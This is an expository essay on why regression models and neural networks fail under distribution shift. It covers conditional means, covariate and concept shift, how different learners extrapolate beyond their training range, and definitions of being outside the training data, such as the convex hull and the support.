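# Why regression-based models extrapolate past patterns and fail when the future differs from training data

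## What a regression model learns, and what it assumes about the future

Regression is a statistical method for predicting an outcome from other quantities. An analyst gathers past cases where both are known, fits a function whose predictions come as close as possible to the recorded outcomes on average, and applies it to new cases whose outcomes are still unknown. Grid operators forecast electricity demand this way, and hospitals estimate which patients will need readmission. Shalizi (2024), in *Regression*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, traces the name to nineteenth-century studies of heredity, which found that unusually tall parents tend to have children who are taller than average but not quite as tall as their parents. The line relating the two heights became known as "the regression line". In a broad sense, the term also covers classifiers, which sort inputs such as photographs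 into categories, because they fit the probability of each category by the same procedure.

Regression models tend to do well on cases that resemble their training data and can do badly on cases that don't. Much of this is due to what the fitting procedure optimises.

### Fitting a function to past cases

Suppose a grid operator wants to predict the day's peak electricity demand from the temperature. The operator collects a few years of daily records, each with a temperature x and a peak demand y in gigawatts, and chooses a family of candidate functions. The simplest is the family of straight lines, b₀ + b₁x, where each choice of b₀ and b₁ gives a different line. The operator also needs a loss, a rule that assigns a penalty to a wrong prediction. With squared error, a prediction of 31 gigawatts on a day that reached 34 has a loss of 3² = 9. Fitting the model means picking the line with the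 lowest average loss over all the recorded days, a procedure called empirical risk minimisation.

For a straight line and squared error, algebra gives the best parameters directly. If E denotes an average, the best slope is (E[XY] − E[X]E[Y]) / (E[X²] − E[X]²), and the best intercept is E[Y] minus the slope times E[X]. A neural network has no such formula, so a computer adjusts its parameters in many small steps that tend to lower the loss, which is still an average over past examples.

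That average already makes the fitted function depend on the past. Electricity demand usually rises in the cold, because of heating, and in the heat, because of cooling, so no straight line can fit it at every temperature. The line with the lowest average loss depends on how many days of each kind the record contains. If only one day in ten was hot, a large error on hot days adds little to the average, so the fitted line will miss those days badly if that makes it slightly more accurate on the other nine.

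### Why squared error leads to the conditional mean

With a rich enough family of functions, the target of the fitting has a simple description. Take first the case with no inputs at all, where the operator must guess one number m for every day. Writing Y − m as (Y − E[Y]) + (E[Y] − m), squaring it and taking the average makes the cross term vanish, which leaves

E[(Y − m)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − m)².

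The variance does not depend on m, and the second term is zero when m equals the mean, so the mean is the best guess. For three days with peaks of 28, 30 and 35 gigawatts, guessing the mean of 31 gives squared errors of 9, 1 and 16, a total of 26. Guessing the middle value, 30, gives a total of 29.

Now let the prediction depend on the temperature. The same argument applies separately to the days at each temperature:

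E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[ Var(Y | X) + (E[Y | X] − f(X))² ].

The best function is therefore the conditional mean, f(x) = E[Y | X = x], which is the average outcome among all cases with the same inputs. Shalizi points out that the derivation needs no assumption about causes. It holds whether the inputs cause the outcome, the outcome causes the inputs, or neither influences the other. Ice cream sales, for example, could help predict electricity demand for as long as the two kept rising together.

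Demand varies around the conditional mean even among days with the same temperature. This variation is noise, and no function of temperature can remove it. At any given input, the expected squared error of a fitted function equals the variance of this noise plus the squared difference between the fitted function and the conditional mean.

A classifier also learns a conditional mean, which in this case is a probability. If the outcome is coded as 1 when a photograph shows a cat and 0 when it doesn't, its average is the share of ones, so the conditional mean is the probability of a cat given the image. Most classifiers minimise a logarithmic loss instead of squared error, but the true probability minimises that loss too. If the true probability at some input is p and the classifier outputs q, the expected loss is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). Its derivative with respect to q is −p/q + (1 −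 p)/(1 − q), which is zero exactly when q = p. The same argument holds for several categories, with one probability for each.

In practice nobody can look up the conditional mean in the data, because temperature is continuous and a record may hold no two days at exactly 23.4 degrees. Any method has to fill in between the recorded points, smooth out the noise and continue the pattern past the last point, and methods differ in how they do this. A method that assumes the wrong shape can still predict better than one that assumes the right shape. Shalizi simulates 20 observations from a nearly flat curve with a tiny, rapid sine wave on it, under heavy noise. A constant predicts new data slightly better than a fitted curve of the correct sine form, with a typical error of 0.54 against 0.55, because 20 noisy points are too few to estimate the wave accurately. So a good score on new data from the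 same source is weak evidence that the fitted function has the right shape.

### The assumption that the future comes from the same source

All the averages above are taken over a distribution, meaning the probabilities with which inputs and outcomes occur together. The training distribution produced the past data. The standard assumption is that past and future cases are all drawn independently from this distribution, which makes them "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.).

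The assumption that the distribution stays the same matters more than the assumption that observations are independent. Days in an electricity record are not independent, since a heatwave can last a week. Shalizi notes that averages of correlated observations still settle on the right value, though at a different speed, provided that the correlations die away fast enough. But if the distribution changes, the averages settle on a value that describes the past.

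A model's error on its training examples is a poor guide to its error on new cases, because the fitting procedure chose the function to make the training error small. *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) explains that the usual statistical guarantees about averages do not hold for a model's error on its own training data. Analysts therefore set some examples aside, fit the model on the rest, and measure its error on the held-out examples. Since these examples had no influence on the function, their average loss is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss on a new case from the same distribution. With many held-out examples, the estimate can be precise. If a classifier gets 90% of 10,000 independent held-out cases right, the standard error of its estimated accuracy is 0.3 percentage points, so its true accuracy on that distribution very probably lies between 89.4% and 90.6%.

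Reusing one test set weakens the guarantee somewhat. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), if analysts choose k models without looking at the n test cases, the performance estimates are off by at most about √(log k / n). If they use earlier test scores to build the next model, the bias can reach about √(k/n). For 100 models and 10,000 cases, leaving constants aside, these bounds are about 2 and 10 percentage points. The same paper cites replication studies in which popular benchmarks showed much less bias than this worst case.

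A held-out score is guaranteed to estimate future performance only if held-out and future cases have the same expected loss. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) notes that under the i.i.d. assumption, correlations present in training will return unchanged at test time, and that this assumption often fails in deployed systems. When the distribution changes, the held-out score still correctly measures performance on the old one. Holding out more old cases would make that measurement more precise, but would not show how the model performs on the new distribution.

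In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict from demographic information whether a person has a job. Its accuracy was 70% on held-out people from West Virginia but 61% on people from Maryland, a drop that could not have been predicted from the West Virginia result alone.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

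A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the distribution of the data the model is later used on. The probability of an input x occurring with an outcome y is P(x) times P(y | x), where P(x) is the probability of the input and P(y | x) is the probability of the outcome given that input. A shift can change either factor.

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. For example, a warmer climate brings more hot days, but electricity demand on a 33-degree day is the same as before. Subpopulation shift, a change in which kinds of example make up a category, is often a covariate shift. Concept shift is a change in P(y | x). For example, households install air conditioning, so demand on a 33-degree day rises. In practice, covariate shift and concept shift often happen together.

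Whether a change counts as concept shift depends partly on what the analyst measured, because a relationship that seems to have changed may be stable once a missing input is included. In the employment example, Cai and colleagues deliberately left education out of the inputs. Education affects employment, and people in Maryland tend to have more of it than people in West Virginia, so people with the same recorded demographics had different chances of having a job in the two states. Given the recorded inputs, this was concept shift. When the researchers added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

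### Splitting the change in error

The two kinds of shift contribute separately to the loss of accuracy, and simple bookkeeping pulls them apart. Let p(x) and q(x) be the old and new frequencies of input x, and let e(x) and e′(x) be the model's average error at that input before and after the change. The total error was the sum of p(x)e(x) and is now the sum of q(x)e′(x). Adding and subtracting the sum of q(x)e(x) gives

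change in error = Σ [q(x) − p(x)] e(x) + Σ q(x) [e′(x) − e(x)].

The first sum is the change in how often each input occurs, weighted by the old error at that input, and measures the effect of covariate shift. The second is the change in error at each input, weighted by the new frequencies, and measures the effect of concept shift. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same split but calls the second part "outcome shift".

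Suppose the grid operator's model has an average squared error of 1 on mild days and 9 on hot days, which corresponds to typical misses of 1 and 3 gigawatts.

| | Share of hot days | Error on mild days | Error on hot days | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training period | 10% | 1 | 9 | 1.8 |
| More hot days | 50% | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| More hot days and a changed relationship | 50% | 1 | 16 | 8.5 |

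The average error rises by 6.7. Covariate shift accounts for 3.2 of that. The share of mild days fell by 0.4, which lowers the average error by 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, and the share of hot days rose by 0.4, which raises it by 0.4 × 9 = 3.6. Concept shift accounts for the other 3.5, because the error increased by 7 on half of the days.

In the second row, the model is no worse on any kind of day than before. It was always weak on hot days, but these were so rare that they hardly affected the held-out average of 1.8. With the rise from 9 to 16, however, the model does get worse on hot days. If its hot-day predictions had matched the old conditional mean, so that the whole 9 was noise, an increase in hot-day demand of √7, or about 2.6 gigawatts, would produce this rise with the noise unchanged.

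The shares depend on the order of the calculation. An analyst who changes the relationship first and the frequencies second would attribute only 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 to concept shift and the remaining 6.0 to covariate shift. The total is the same, but hot days became both more common and harder to predict, and whichever change is made second includes the combined effect. The percentage of a failure that covariate shift "explains" therefore depends on the order chosen.

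The split is still useful because the two kinds of shift have different remedies. Under covariate shift, the operator can often refit the model on the old data with more weight on the rare hot days, at least where the error comes from a poor fit and not from noise. Cai and colleagues tried reweighting on a training set in which people aged 25 or under were heavily overrepresented, and it raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. Under concept shift, the old records describe a relationship that no longer holds, so the analyst needs new outcomes or, as with education, a missing input.

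An average can also hide a model's poor performance in one group. Singh and colleagues imagine a model that predicts hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy at one hospital and 83% at another. Even that small difference could come from a serious failure in one small group of patients, so they apply the split within subgroups.

### Inputs that the past never produced

The calculation requires the old error e(x) at every input that occurs in the new period. Suppose the hottest day on record reached 36 degrees and a later day reaches 45. The old frequency p(x) at 45 degrees was zero, and e(x) is unknown because there is no past day at that temperature to measure it on. Statisticians call the set of inputs that a distribution can produce its support. A longer record would fill in days that were possible but happened to be missing, but no amount of data from the old distribution can provide the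 error at inputs outside its support.

Cai and colleagues work around the gap by comparing old and new errors only on inputs common to both periods, and counting the poor performance on rare or unseen inputs in a separate term. When they trained the employment model only on people aged 25 and under, that term accounted for most of the accuracy it lost on the general population. Reweighting can't fix this, because the training data contains no one over 25 to give more weight to. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

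The same problem affects the definition of concept shift. To tell whether the relationship at 45 degrees has changed, one needs to know what it was before, and the training distribution does not determine P(y | x) at inputs to which it gives no probability. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the usual measure of concept shift is then arbitrary and that nobody can estimate it from samples. Their alternative pairs new inputs with old ones, keeping the distances within pairs small overall, and compares the outcomes in each pair. A day at 45 degrees would mostly be paired with the hottest days on record. One can estimate this new measure, but demand at 45 degrees may differ from demand at 36 simply because the same curve keeps rising, and the measure counts that difference as concept shift too.

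The operator's fitted line still gives a prediction at 45 degrees. That prediction depends on data from days below 36 degrees and on the decision to fit a straight line. The held-out error of 1.8 is not evidence of whether the prediction is right.

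## How different learners continue a pattern beyond the data

Two functions can agree on the support of the training distribution and differ everywhere else. They then have the same error on any training or held-out set from that distribution, so neither fitting nor testing can distinguish them. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) point out in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* that any statistical guarantee in a region without data needs an additional assumption.

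A fitted model's predictions beyond its training data depend on the learner's inductive bias, the assumptions it uses to choose among the functions that fit the data. An analyst makes some of these assumptions deliberately, such as by choosing a straight line. Others come with the method and are easy to overlook, such as how a decision tree divides up its inputs.

A learner trains on noise-free data from y = x², with inputs spread evenly from 0 to 10, and then predicts y at x = 15. The correct answer is 225 if the curve continues, but 100 if it levels off at x = 10. Both curves produce the same training data, so the learner makes the same prediction p in either case. The two errors, |225 − p| and |100 − p|, add up to at least 125, so at least one of them is 62.5 or more, however much data the analyst collects between 0 and 10.

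### Six continuations of the same curve

The best straight line through these data has a slope of 10 and an intercept of about −16.7, so it predicts 133 at x = 15. A quadratic, b₀ + b₁x + b₂x², recovers the curve exactly and predicts 225. The nearest-neighbour method copies the outcome of the closest training input, which gives 100.

A regression tree splits the inputs into intervals, called leaves, and predicts the average outcome in each. If the last leaf covers 9 to 10 and the average there is about 90, the tree also predicts about 90 for every larger x.

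A neural network with ReLU units (explained below) tends to continue in a straight line. If it keeps the curve's slope at the edge, which is 20, it predicts 100 + 5 × 20 = 200. In practice the slope may differ, because the network approximates the curve with a chain of straight pieces. If the last piece were the best line for the data between 8 and 10, the prediction would be about 189.

A Gaussian process starts from a prior mean, a default prediction that the analyst chooses, and adds a contribution from each training point. A function called the kernel controls how quickly these contributions fade with distance. With a short-range kernel, the contributions are almost zero at x = 15, so the prediction returns to roughly the prior mean. If the analyst set the prior mean to the average training outcome, the prediction is about 33.

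| Learner | Prediction at x = 15 | Error if the curve continues (225) | Error if it levels off (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 225 | 0 | 125 |
| ReLU network keeping the edge slope | 200 | 25 | 100 |
| Straight line | 133 | 92 | 33 |
| Nearest neighbour | 100 | 125 | 0 |
| Tree | 90 | 135 | 10 |
| Gaussian process, short-range kernel | 33 | 192 | 67 |

The ranking almost reverses when the curve levels off. The quadratic goes from best to worst, while nearest neighbour and the tree, which were far off before, are now the closest. Errors on held-out data between 0 and 10 would not have predicted this change. On such data the straight line is the worst of the six, with a typical error of about 7.5, yet it beats both the quadratic and the ReLU network at x = 15 if the curve is flat there.

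*Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) shows the same kind of disagreement between models on a cubic curve with training inputs between −2 and 2. A linear model missed the bends, and a forest of trees gave flat predictions outside the training range. A neural network with 100 hidden units fitted the training data almost perfectly but gave arbitrary predictions outside that range. The paper also cites a proof by Dong and Ma that two networks can agree perfectly on one distribution and differ greatly on a wider one.

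### Can a model predict values outside its training range?

*Why Don't Machine Learning Models Extrapolate?*, a blog post about drug discovery, repeats the common claim that a machine learning model can only predict values within the range of its training set. To illustrate this, the author trained three models on 750 molecules with molecular weights under 400, then tested them on molecules weighing 500 to 800. Nearly all predictions from the boosted decision trees and the neural network were below 400, and they had no correlation with the true weights. Linear regression, included as a control, predicted values above 400 and extrapolated well.

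The control shows that the claim is false as a general rule, and it shows when a linear model can be right. The regression's inputs were counts of the chemical fragments in each molecule. A molecule's weight is the sum of its atoms' weights, so it is close to a linear function of these counts, even for heavier molecules.

A single regression tree predicts an average of training outcomes, so its predictions cannot exceed the largest outcome in the training data. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, so it has the same limit. *Extrapolation is tough for trees!* (2016) shows this with simulated data that follow the line y = 3 + 0.3x, plus noise, up to about x = 100. A single tree predicts 31 for every x above 84. At x = 150 the line reaches 48, but a random forest and boosted trees still predict values near the top of the observed outcomes. Linear regression and a small neural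 network roughly continue the trend.

Boosted trees are a partial exception because boosting adds trees together instead of averaging them, and fits each new tree to the remaining errors. Suppose untreated patients have an outcome of 0, patients given only treatment A or only treatment B have an outcome of 10, and no patient in the training data received both. Boosted trees that each split on one input would learn to add 10 for A and 10 for B, so they would predict 20 for a patient given both, twice the largest outcome in training. With only one input, as in the simulated line, their predictions stay flat beyond the last split.

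Neural networks can also predict values outside the range of outcomes in their training data. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on y = x² for x between −3 and 3, where y never exceeds 9. At x = 200, one network predicted about 1,100, well above 9 but far short of the true value, 40,000.

### Why ReLU networks continue in straight lines

A neural network computes weighted sums of its inputs, passes each sum through a fixed function called the activation, and repeats this over one or more layers. ReLU is an activation that outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. With a single input and one hidden layer, the network computes

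f(x) = c + Σ aⱼ max(0, wⱼx + bⱼ).

Each term is flat on one side of the point −bⱼ/wⱼ and a sloping line on the other, so the sum is made of connected straight pieces. Beyond the outermost bend, the function is a straight line. This does not determine the prediction at x = 15, because the outermost bend could be at 12 or at 1,000.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved how quickly the predictions of such a ReLU network approach a straight line along any direction v from the origin. As t grows, a further step of length h from the point tv changes the prediction by an amount that approaches βᵥh, where βᵥ is a constant for that direction. The slope comes within ε of βᵥ once t is of order 1/ε, so halving the deviation takes roughly twice the distance. The slope can differ between directions, which lets a ReLU network represent a V shape such as |x|.

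The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer that minimise squared error in the neural tangent kernel regime, which assumes an infinitely wide layer, random starting weights of a particular scale, and training by infinitely small steps. No real network meets these conditions, so the researchers also ran experiments. They trained ordinary networks on curved functions in over 2,000 combinations of data and training settings. They then followed each network along 5,000 random directions, starting at the edge of the training data, and fitted a straight line to its predictions. In more than 96% of cases the fit had an R² above 0.99, where 1 means perfectly straight. The word "always" in the paper's main text is therefore slightly too strong, but the threshold is demanding, since a line fitted to x² over the same stretch would have an R² of only about 0.96.

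A ReLU network can therefore predict accurately far from its training data only if the true function is nearly linear along each direction from the origin. In the experiments, networks failed outside the training range on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They extrapolated well on linear functions and, with suitable training settings, on the sum of the inputs' absolute values.

A ReLU network needs the right training data to extrapolate even a linear function. Xu and colleagues prove that, as the number of examples grows, the network converges to the correct function everywhere if the training distribution covers a connected region that every ray from the origin passes through. A cube around the origin is enough. Ordinary linear regression needs much less, because it estimates only one slope per input. A ReLU network may have a different slope in every direction, so data in one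 direction can leave the slope in another undetermined. When the researchers held one input constant during training, or allowed some inputs to take only positive values, errors outside the training data became much larger.

Networks with other activation functions extrapolate differently. In the experiment by Rocha and colleagues, a network with sigmoid units, whose outputs level off at both ends, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The network that predicted 1,100 used GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU common in language models. A single GELU unit is nearly flat on one side, but the network grew on both sides because some of its units rose to the left and others to the right. Between −6 and 6, the GELU network followed the true curve more closely than the ReLU and sigmoid networks did.

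Xu and colleagues also tried units that square their input. Two-layer networks of these units extrapolated quadratic functions well, but four-layer networks did not, because stacking the layers produces higher powers of x.

### Why some networks drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) report in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that the predictions of image and text models often move towards a single value instead as inputs become less like the training data. This value is close to the best constant prediction, which is the average training outcome for squared error and the share of each category for a classifier.

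They tested this on eight datasets, including photographs, skin images and product reviews. To measure how unusual a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. They compared the classifier's score with the distance between the network's predictions and the best constant prediction. Across three loss functions and several kinds of network, this distance tended to shrink as the test data became easier to tell apart from the training data.

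The researchers attribute the drift to the way each layer's weights learn to respond mainly to a few patterns that are common in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns less well, so its signal weakens from layer to layer, leaving mainly the biases, which are constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. In the trained networks they examined, the biases alone produced an output close to the best constant.

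The drift has exceptions. When the researchers altered images to fool a digit classifier, its predictions moved further from the constant. One type of random noise added to photographs had the same effect on a network that estimates people's ages. The network predicted higher ages for noisier pictures, possibly because it treated rough texture as wrinkles.

This result is compatible with the theorem on ReLU networks, even though a sloping line does not settle at a constant, because the two concern different ways of leaving the training data. Xu and colleagues move outwards along a fixed direction, so the input keeps getting larger. Kang and colleagues study images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. A sketch of a dog combines pixel values differently from a photograph of one, and so lies in a different direction, but it is not a larger input. Their theory is also restricted to inputs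 of bounded size.

A network can have a steep slope βᵥ in directions that were common in training and a slope near zero in unfamiliar ones. Its predictions can therefore be linear along every direction but nearly constant on most unfamiliar images. In the x² example, x = 15 lies in the same direction as the training inputs, so the network is more likely to predict 200, as the straight-line result suggests, than the average of 33.

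Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference partly to architecture. A classifier's probabilities cannot exceed 1, and many networks contain normalisation layers, which keep internal values within bounds. This can be only part of the explanation, because Kang and colleagues also observed the drift in models that predict unbounded numbers and found the same weakening signal in networks without normalisation layers.

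Whether the drift does harm depends on the loss function. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible answer in a ten-category image task, with rewards of +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Guessing a label without looking at the image earns an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so declining has the highest reward in the best constant prediction. As the images became noisier, the network declined more often. An ordinary classifier, trained without that option, almost never declined.

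### Building the right curve into a model

The quadratic predicted the continuing curve correctly because the functions it can fit include x². One can also think of it as a linear regression with x² as an extra input. All the curvature is then in the input, and the model only has to continue a straight line.

Xu and colleagues propose that neural networks extrapolate well when the inputs or the architecture already contain the task's nonlinear steps. One of their tests is finding the shortest route through a network of roads. A standard algorithm repeatedly updates the distance from the start to each junction. It adds each neighbouring junction's distance to the length of the connecting road, then takes the minimum of these sums, which is the nonlinear step. Networks with a built-in minimum extrapolated well to larger maps and longer roads. Networks that summed over the neighbours instead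 had to learn the minimum from data, and did worse.

The researchers also trained networks to predict how stars move under gravity. In training, the stars were always at least 30 metres apart in the simulation's units, and in one test they were 1 to 20 metres apart. Predictions improved when the researchers supplied the gravitational term, mass times displacement divided by distance cubed, as an input. The network could have computed this term from the original inputs, but supplying it meant the network didn't have to learn a curve that it would have continued wrongly.

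A model can extrapolate badly even when its family of functions includes the right one. Rocha and colleagues give the example of a sawtooth line with fifty teeth. A ReLU network can represent it exactly, but training data that cover only three teeth don't determine where the other bends are. Choosing a suitable family also requires the analyst to know the right form in advance. An analyst who adds x² as an input will be badly wrong if the curve levels off at 10.

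### Methods that state their assumption

Some methods make their assumption about extrapolation explicit, so an analyst can judge whether it is plausible. Engression, proposed by Shen and Meinshausen, makes an assumption about where the noise enters. The usual regression model, y = g(x) + η, adds the noise η to the outcome. Engression is designed for cases where the noise is added to the input first, so that y = g(x + η).

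Suppose g(x) = x² and the noise ranges from −2 to 2. At x = 10, the outcomes then range from 8² = 64 to 12² = 144, so the data contain values of the curve for inputs up to 12, even though no recorded input exceeds 10. If the curve levelled off at 100, no outcome would be higher than that, so the data now differ between the two cases. Engression uses this information by fitting the whole distribution of outcomes at each x, while least squares fits only the average. If g is increasing and q is, say, the 90th percentile of the noise, then the 90th percentile of y at x is g(x + q), the value of the curve q units further along.

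Engression needs g to be strictly increasing or strictly decreasing, and it can extrapolate further when the noise is larger. In this example, the noise provides information about the curve up to 12, but not as far as 15. If the noise affects only the outcome, the data contain no such information beyond the training range. Engression then continues the curve linearly for the quadratic models that Shen and Meinshausen analyse.

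Extreme value theory makes an assumption about rare values. Above a high threshold u, the distribution of many quantities is close to a standard form, the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X > x | X > u) ≈ (1 + γ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ).

Here σ sets the scale and γ determines how quickly large values become rare. Suppose the temperature exceeds 33 degrees on 1% of days, and σ is 2. If γ is −0.2, the formula gives an upper limit of 43 degrees, so a 45-degree day is impossible. If γ is 0, the formula becomes exp(−(x − u)/σ), and a 45-degree day occurs about once in 110 years. An analyst has to estimate γ from the few days above the threshold. Engelke and colleagues state that the theory treats extremes as rare draws from the same distribution as the training data, so it doesn't cover a change in climate.

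This gives the chance of a 45-degree day but not the electricity demand on it. Estimating demand requires an assumption about how temperature and demand behave together at extreme values. One such model converts both to a standard scale, with X for temperature and Y for demand, and assumes that when X is large, Y is approximately aX + X^b Z, where a and b are constants and the distribution of Z no longer depends on X. Progression, a regression method from the same field, makes a similar conversion and also assumes a simple relationship between input and outcome at the edge of the data.

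Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, instead assume that the true function is holomorphic, a very strong form of smoothness. A holomorphic function that equals x² between 0 and 10 must equal x² everywhere, which rules out the curve that levels off. This removes the ambiguity in principle, but small errors can still grow enormously outside the data. By a classical result, two polynomials of degree 10 that differ by at most 0.001 between 0 and 10 can differ by as much as 262 at x = 15. For degree 2, the difference is at most 0.007.

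With one or a few inputs, avoiding this instability makes learning much slower. Adcock and colleagues show that learning can be faster with very many inputs, if the function is smoother in some of them than in others. They take training inputs between −1 and 1 and test inputs from a wider range, between −ω and ω. With m training examples and no noise, the largest error in the wider range falls roughly as m^(1−1/p). A smaller p means faster learning but requires a smoother function. For p = ½, the error falls roughly as 1/m.

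How far this reaches depends on the condition

(ζ^(2/p − 1) − 1) · B < ε, with ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1).

The function's smoothness determines B and ε, and a smoother function has a smaller B for the same ε. For p = ½, widening the region by 10% requires B below about 0.36ε, while doubling its width requires B below about 0.02ε and therefore a much smoother function.

Rocha and colleagues argue that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes something structurally equivalent to the process that produced the data. Adcock and colleagues' result counts against so strong a claim, because the polynomials they fit remain approximations, yet the error outside the training region shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. They prove a similar result for neural networks, but only for families of networks constructed to imitate these polynomials, so the guarantee does not cover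 networks trained in the usual way.

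## What counts as outside the training data

The electricity model had no training data above 36 degrees, so a 45-degree day is clearly outside it. The boundary is harder to draw when a model has thousands of inputs. Researchers define "outside" in several ways, and a new case can be outside the training data by some definitions but not others.

### Range, convex hull and support

Under the simplest definition, a case is outside the training data if any single input is outside the range seen in training. Yousefzadeh (2022), in *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?*, gives the example of a model that recommends a procedure for a patient older or younger than everyone in its training set. This definition misses unusual combinations of inputs. In the earlier example, no training patient received both treatments A and B, yet a patient given both is still within the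 range of each input.

The convex hull excludes this case. It contains every weighted average of the training points, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. For a single input, the hull is the range. For two inputs, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. If 1 means receiving a treatment and 0 means not receiving it, the training patients are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their hull is a triangle that does not contain (1, 1).

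The hull can also contain inputs unlike anything in the data. If the grid operator's records came only from winter days between −5 and 5 degrees and summer days between 25 and 36, a 15-degree day would be inside the hull but outside the support, because the process that produced the records never yields such a day. Demand is lowest in mild weather, so a model that joined the two groups with a straight line would overestimate it, and such errors between training points can be as bad as errors beyond them.

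### Why almost every new image is outside the hull

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, define interpolation as predicting for a point inside the convex hull of the training data, and argue that models with many input variables almost never do it. They start from a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier ones tends to 0 if N is below 2^(d/2)/d, and to 1 if N is above it. The theorem describes a limit, but as a rough guide, the threshold is about 50 points for 20 dimensions and 11 trillion for 100.

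Part of the reason is that most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. In 100 dimensions, 63% of it is in the outermost 1% of the radius. A new point is outside the hull if it lies further out than every training point in at least one direction, and more dimensions provide many more directions.

The range check is far more lenient because it tests each input separately. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values. If these were independent, each value in a new image would have a 2 in 50,001 chance of being a new maximum or minimum relative to 50,000 training images, so the new image would be within every range about 88% of the time. The theorem's threshold for the hull with 3,072 inputs is about 10^459 examples.

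Real pixels are not independent, so Balestriero and colleagues also checked standard image collections. The share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell towards zero as the researchers included more pixels. The same happened with the features that a trained network computes from an image. They tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, with a million training images. Using 10 randomly chosen features out of 512, 90% of test images were inside the hull. The share was 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30.

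If the hull is the boundary, the claim that models "only interpolate" is false, because image classifiers extrapolate on nearly every photograph they are given. But the test photographs come from the same collections as the training photographs, so they are inside the support and the ordinary held-out guarantee applies to them. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) likewise notes that with high-dimensional data, a model must extrapolate in this sense even when the distribution has not changed. Being outside the hull is therefore a poor indicator of whether a case is unlike the training data, and the result does not show that models can handle cases that are unlike it. Balestriero and colleagues also conclude that this definition of extrapolation does not predict performance.

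The hull also depends on how the analyst represents the inputs. If a model trains on the whole numbers from 0 to 10 and then predicts at 3.5, it is interpolating by any definition. Now suppose the analyst adds x² as a second input, so each training example becomes a point (x, x²) on a curve. The new example is at (3.5, 12.25). The hull's lower edge there is the line joining (3, 9) and (4, 16), which passes through (3.5, 12.5). The new point is just below that edge, which puts it outside the hull, so the same prediction now counts as extrapolation.

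In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replies to Balestriero and colleagues using this kind of curvature. A network's features may lie on a curved surface with few dimensions inside a space with many, and the hull should then be measured along the surface. To find the surface, Bonnasse-Gahot trained a second network to compress an image classifier's 128 features into a handful of numbers and reconstruct the features from them. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, kept the classifier's accuracy almost unchanged. In these compressed coordinates, the vast majority of test images were inside the hull.

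Compression can itself make points appear to lie inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which is outside the hull of the others, and applied eight common methods for drawing such data in two dimensions. In the resulting pictures, some corners fell inside the hull of the others. Bonnasse-Gahot's compressed coordinates are more credible because they retain the information that the classifier needs, but the experiments cover only handwritten digits and small photographs. For a given number of dimensions, the share of test images inside the hull had no obvious relation to accuracy, and distance to the nearest training examples predicted errors better.

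### Reweighting and the support

Reweighting, the remedy for covariate shift, works only within the support. With p(x) and q(x) again as the old and new frequencies of input x, each training example gets the weight q(x)/p(x). The average error in the new period is then a weighted average over the old one:

Σ q(x) e(x) = Σ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · e(x).

In the grid example, hot days rose from 10% to 50% of days. Each past hot day therefore gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each mild day a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. In a record of 1,000 days, the 100 hot days and the 900 mild days now count as 500 each. The weighted average of the old errors is 0.9 × 0.56 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 × 9, or about 5.0, which matches the error the model would have in the hotter period. Refitting the model with these weights therefore minimises the error for the new mix of days, as long as demand at each temperature stays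 the same.

Weighting reduces precision. A common measure of how much information weighted data contain is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each example. Here it equals 360, so the 1,000 weighted days contain roughly as much information as 360 unweighted ones. If only 1% of past days had been hot, each hot day would need a weight of 50, and the whole record would contain about as much information as 40 unweighted days.

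If the old frequency is zero, the weight requires a division by zero. Suppose that no past day reached 45 degrees, but 10% of days in the new period do. The weighted sum over past days covers only the other 90%, so the weighted loss is the same whatever the model predicts for a 45-degree day.

### Regions covered in the model's representation

Whether an input counts as new also depends on how the model describes it. If a materials database contains no magnesium, every magnesium compound has a probability of zero under that database. But a model may describe magnesium by its electronegativity (how strongly it attracts electrons) and its place in the periodic table, and magnesium is close to elements in the database on both properties. This suggests another definition, in which a case is outside the data if it falls in a region of the model's internal representation with few or no training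 examples.

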